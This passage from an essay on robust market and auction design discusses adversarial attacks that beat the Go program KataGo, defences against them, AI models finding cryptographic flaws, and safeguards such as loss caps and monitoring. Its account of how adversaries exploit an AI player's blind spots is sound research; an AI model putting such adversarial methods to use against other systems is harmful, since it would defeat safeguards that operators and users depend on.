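The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo without lookahead search, after training with 0.13 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo. The researchers then barred KataGo from passing until passing could no longer affect the result, and trained a second adversary, which got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured it. The second adversary won more than 97 per cent of games against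 KataGo at a superhuman setting, and 72 per cent when KataGo's search made 10 million visits to possible positions before each move. Its training took less than 14 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo.

Amateurs can beat both adversaries at Go. KataGo's training was a vast search for winning play, but it rarely reached the positions where the program was weak. A much smaller search aimed at KataGo itself found those positions.

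Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* The first was training on examples of the ring attack, which KataGo's developer had already begun. For the second, the researchers put an earlier version of KataGo through nine rounds of attack and defence. For the third, they trained a new Go program with a different type of neural network. The original adversary almost never beat the defended programs, but newly trained adversaries did.

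| Defence | Main reported win rate of a new adversary | Win rate when the program made 65,536 visits per move |
|---|---|---|
| Training on examples of the attack | 92% | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 90% | 42% |
| Different type of network | 78% | 78% |

The defences did increase the computation needed for an attack. One adversary won 81 per cent of games against the program from the nine rounds, but only 4 per cent when that program searched eight times as much. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any fixed attack took little computation, whereas finding new attacks took 18 times as much as training the defences.

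KataGo's developer, commenting on *Beyond the Board*, suggests that an adversary settles on one or two of the program's many flaws and never finds the rest. If so, fixing the exploit that a search returns is little evidence of how many remain. *Position* (2025) describes the same cycle in other machine-learning systems, where each new defence stops the known attacks and then somebody invents a new attack.

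These flaws were in a player, not in the rules of Go, so the results are direct evidence about simulated bidders trained by self-play and about real markets where such programs bid. They are only an analogy for loopholes in an auction's rules.

### The designer's head start

The best reply to the argument that participants will search better than the simulator is that the designer can search first. She can use the same models as the participants and fix the flaws she finds before any money is at stake.

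Cryptographers had such a success in July 2026, when Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses*. HAWK is a method for signing digital messages that the US standards agency NIST was still evaluating. The work took about 60 hours, as eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES* reports, and no system in use depended on HAWK. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thought there could be no better time for AI to get good at breaking codes, because so many new standards were still under consideration.

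Some designers may get better models than the participants have. OpenAI said it would at first restrict the strongest cybersecurity abilities of its Astra model to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). But that advantage is temporary, and a mechanism may run for years. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) predicts that AI will eventually strengthen defences, but more slowly than it strengthens attacks.

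The evidence is mixed on whether AI models are better at finding flaws or repairing them. In Huang and colleagues' blockchain tests, the best model identified the type of flaw in 56.4 per cent of cases, more than twice the best rate of successful repair. In *BountyBench* (2025), which values tasks by the rewards that companies had paid for them, AI agents completed $14,793.50 worth of repairs and $5,825 worth of detection. The benchmarks use different flaws and different tests of success, and *BountyBench* doesn't measure the extra care needed to satisfy the people who review a repair. A repair to a market also has to work against participants who respond to it.

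### Proofs and what they take for granted

If a designer can choose a mechanism with a proof that no strategy beats the intended one, participants gain nothing within the modelled game by searching better than the simulator. For example, Vickrey proved that no bid in a second-price auction does better than bidding one's true value, so participants won't find a better bid however much they search.

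Participants can still find strategies that violate the proof's assumptions. In the earlier example, a bidder who values a painting at 100 faces a rival bid of 80. If an accomplice of the seller can read the sealed bids before the deadline, he can enter a false bid of 99, so the winner pays 99 instead of 80. Bidding one's true value is then no longer the best strategy. Vickrey's theorem is still correct, but the auction no longer meets its conditions.

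Online markets rely on cryptography to keep bids secret and to show who sent them. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) reported that tests of unreleased models had led each company independently to flaws in cryptographic methods that internet security relies on. The flaws are mathematical, so they were there before anyone noticed them. The companies named no algorithms, and said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's newer post-quantum standards. Both plan to move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027.

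Few auction simulations would include an attack on the encryption, and an auction designer could hardly be expected to look for one. A mechanism can therefore become unsafe even if its rules stay the same and its proof is correct.

A formally verified protocol can also fail because its implementation is flawed. *STADS* (2018) recounts that in July 2017 a hacker stole $31 million on the Ethereum blockchain through such a flaw.

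### Limiting losses from exploits nobody foresaw

Some measures reduce the damage from an exploit without requiring the designer to know what it is. Each has a drawback, and most give participants something new to manipulate.

A loss cap limits how much anyone can take out in a given period. Suppose an exploit earns $5,000 per auction, there are 100 auctions a day, and the operator needs three days to notice. The loss is $1.5 million. A cap of $20,000 per account per day reduces the loss to $60,000 if the attacker has one account, but an attacker with 25 accounts could still take the full $1.5 million. A cap on the whole market works without identifying who owns each account, but a trader could use up the day's allowance early to shut out rivals. Either kind can block large honest trades. A cap that works also makes searching for exploits less attractive, because spending $20,000 to find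 one that can earn only $10,000 loses money.

With a staged launch, the designer starts small and expands if nothing goes wrong. This delays the benefits of the new mechanism, and the first stage may go well only because a participant who has found an exploit is saving it for the full launch. Suppose an exploit would earn $10,000 in the pilot and $1 million after the full launch. If there is more than a 1 per cent chance that using it in the pilot will lead the designer to notice and close it, the participant does better to wait. Participants who expect the pilot to determine the final rules may also bid to influence those rules in their favour.

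Monitoring can catch exploits that no test included, as it did with JPMorgan's bids in California, though only after months of losses. The main drawback is false alarms. If one auction in 10,000 involves an exploit, and a monitor flags 99 per cent of auctions with exploits and 1 per cent of those without, it will raise about 100 false alarms for each exploit it catches. Traders who learn what triggers the monitor can stay just below the threshold, or trade with a rival in a way that makes the rival look suspicious.

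The power to suspend trading limits losses only if the operator acts fast enough. In *Hydration exploited for $2.23 million*, White describes an attacker who forged a price update so that a lending system valued a little collateral at billions of dollars, and then borrowed against it. The operators paused the network only after the attacker had the money. Freezing stolen funds also depends on speed. In *Chainflip loses $12 million to apparent key compromise*, White reports that the thief quickly exchanged the stolen tokens and moved the proceeds to a service where their issuers could not freeze them.

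An automatic suspension is faster but easier to abuse. If a sudden jump in price stops an auction and forces a rerun, a bidder who is about to lose can cause the jump. A suspension also hurts honest participants, who can't sell during it even if they urgently need to.

A designer who cannot change the rules may have no remedy. On 6 December, Abrams (2026) reported in *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak* a warning that today's computers could break a cryptographic system used by Tornado Cash, a service that hides the source of payments. Ethereum itself and ordinary wallets were safe. According to White, in *Assume it's cooked*, Tornado Cash held about $491 million and nobody can change its contracts, so the Ethereum Foundation could only tell users to withdraw their money over the coming weeks.

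Its designers had a reason to give up the power to change the rules. Participants have to trust an operator who has that power, and anyone who steals the operator's credentials gets it too. Participants may also spend money lobbying for amendments instead of bidding. The designer can reduce these risks by stating in advance which rules may change and giving notice of each change, but notice of a repair also reveals the weakness to everyone before the repair takes effect.
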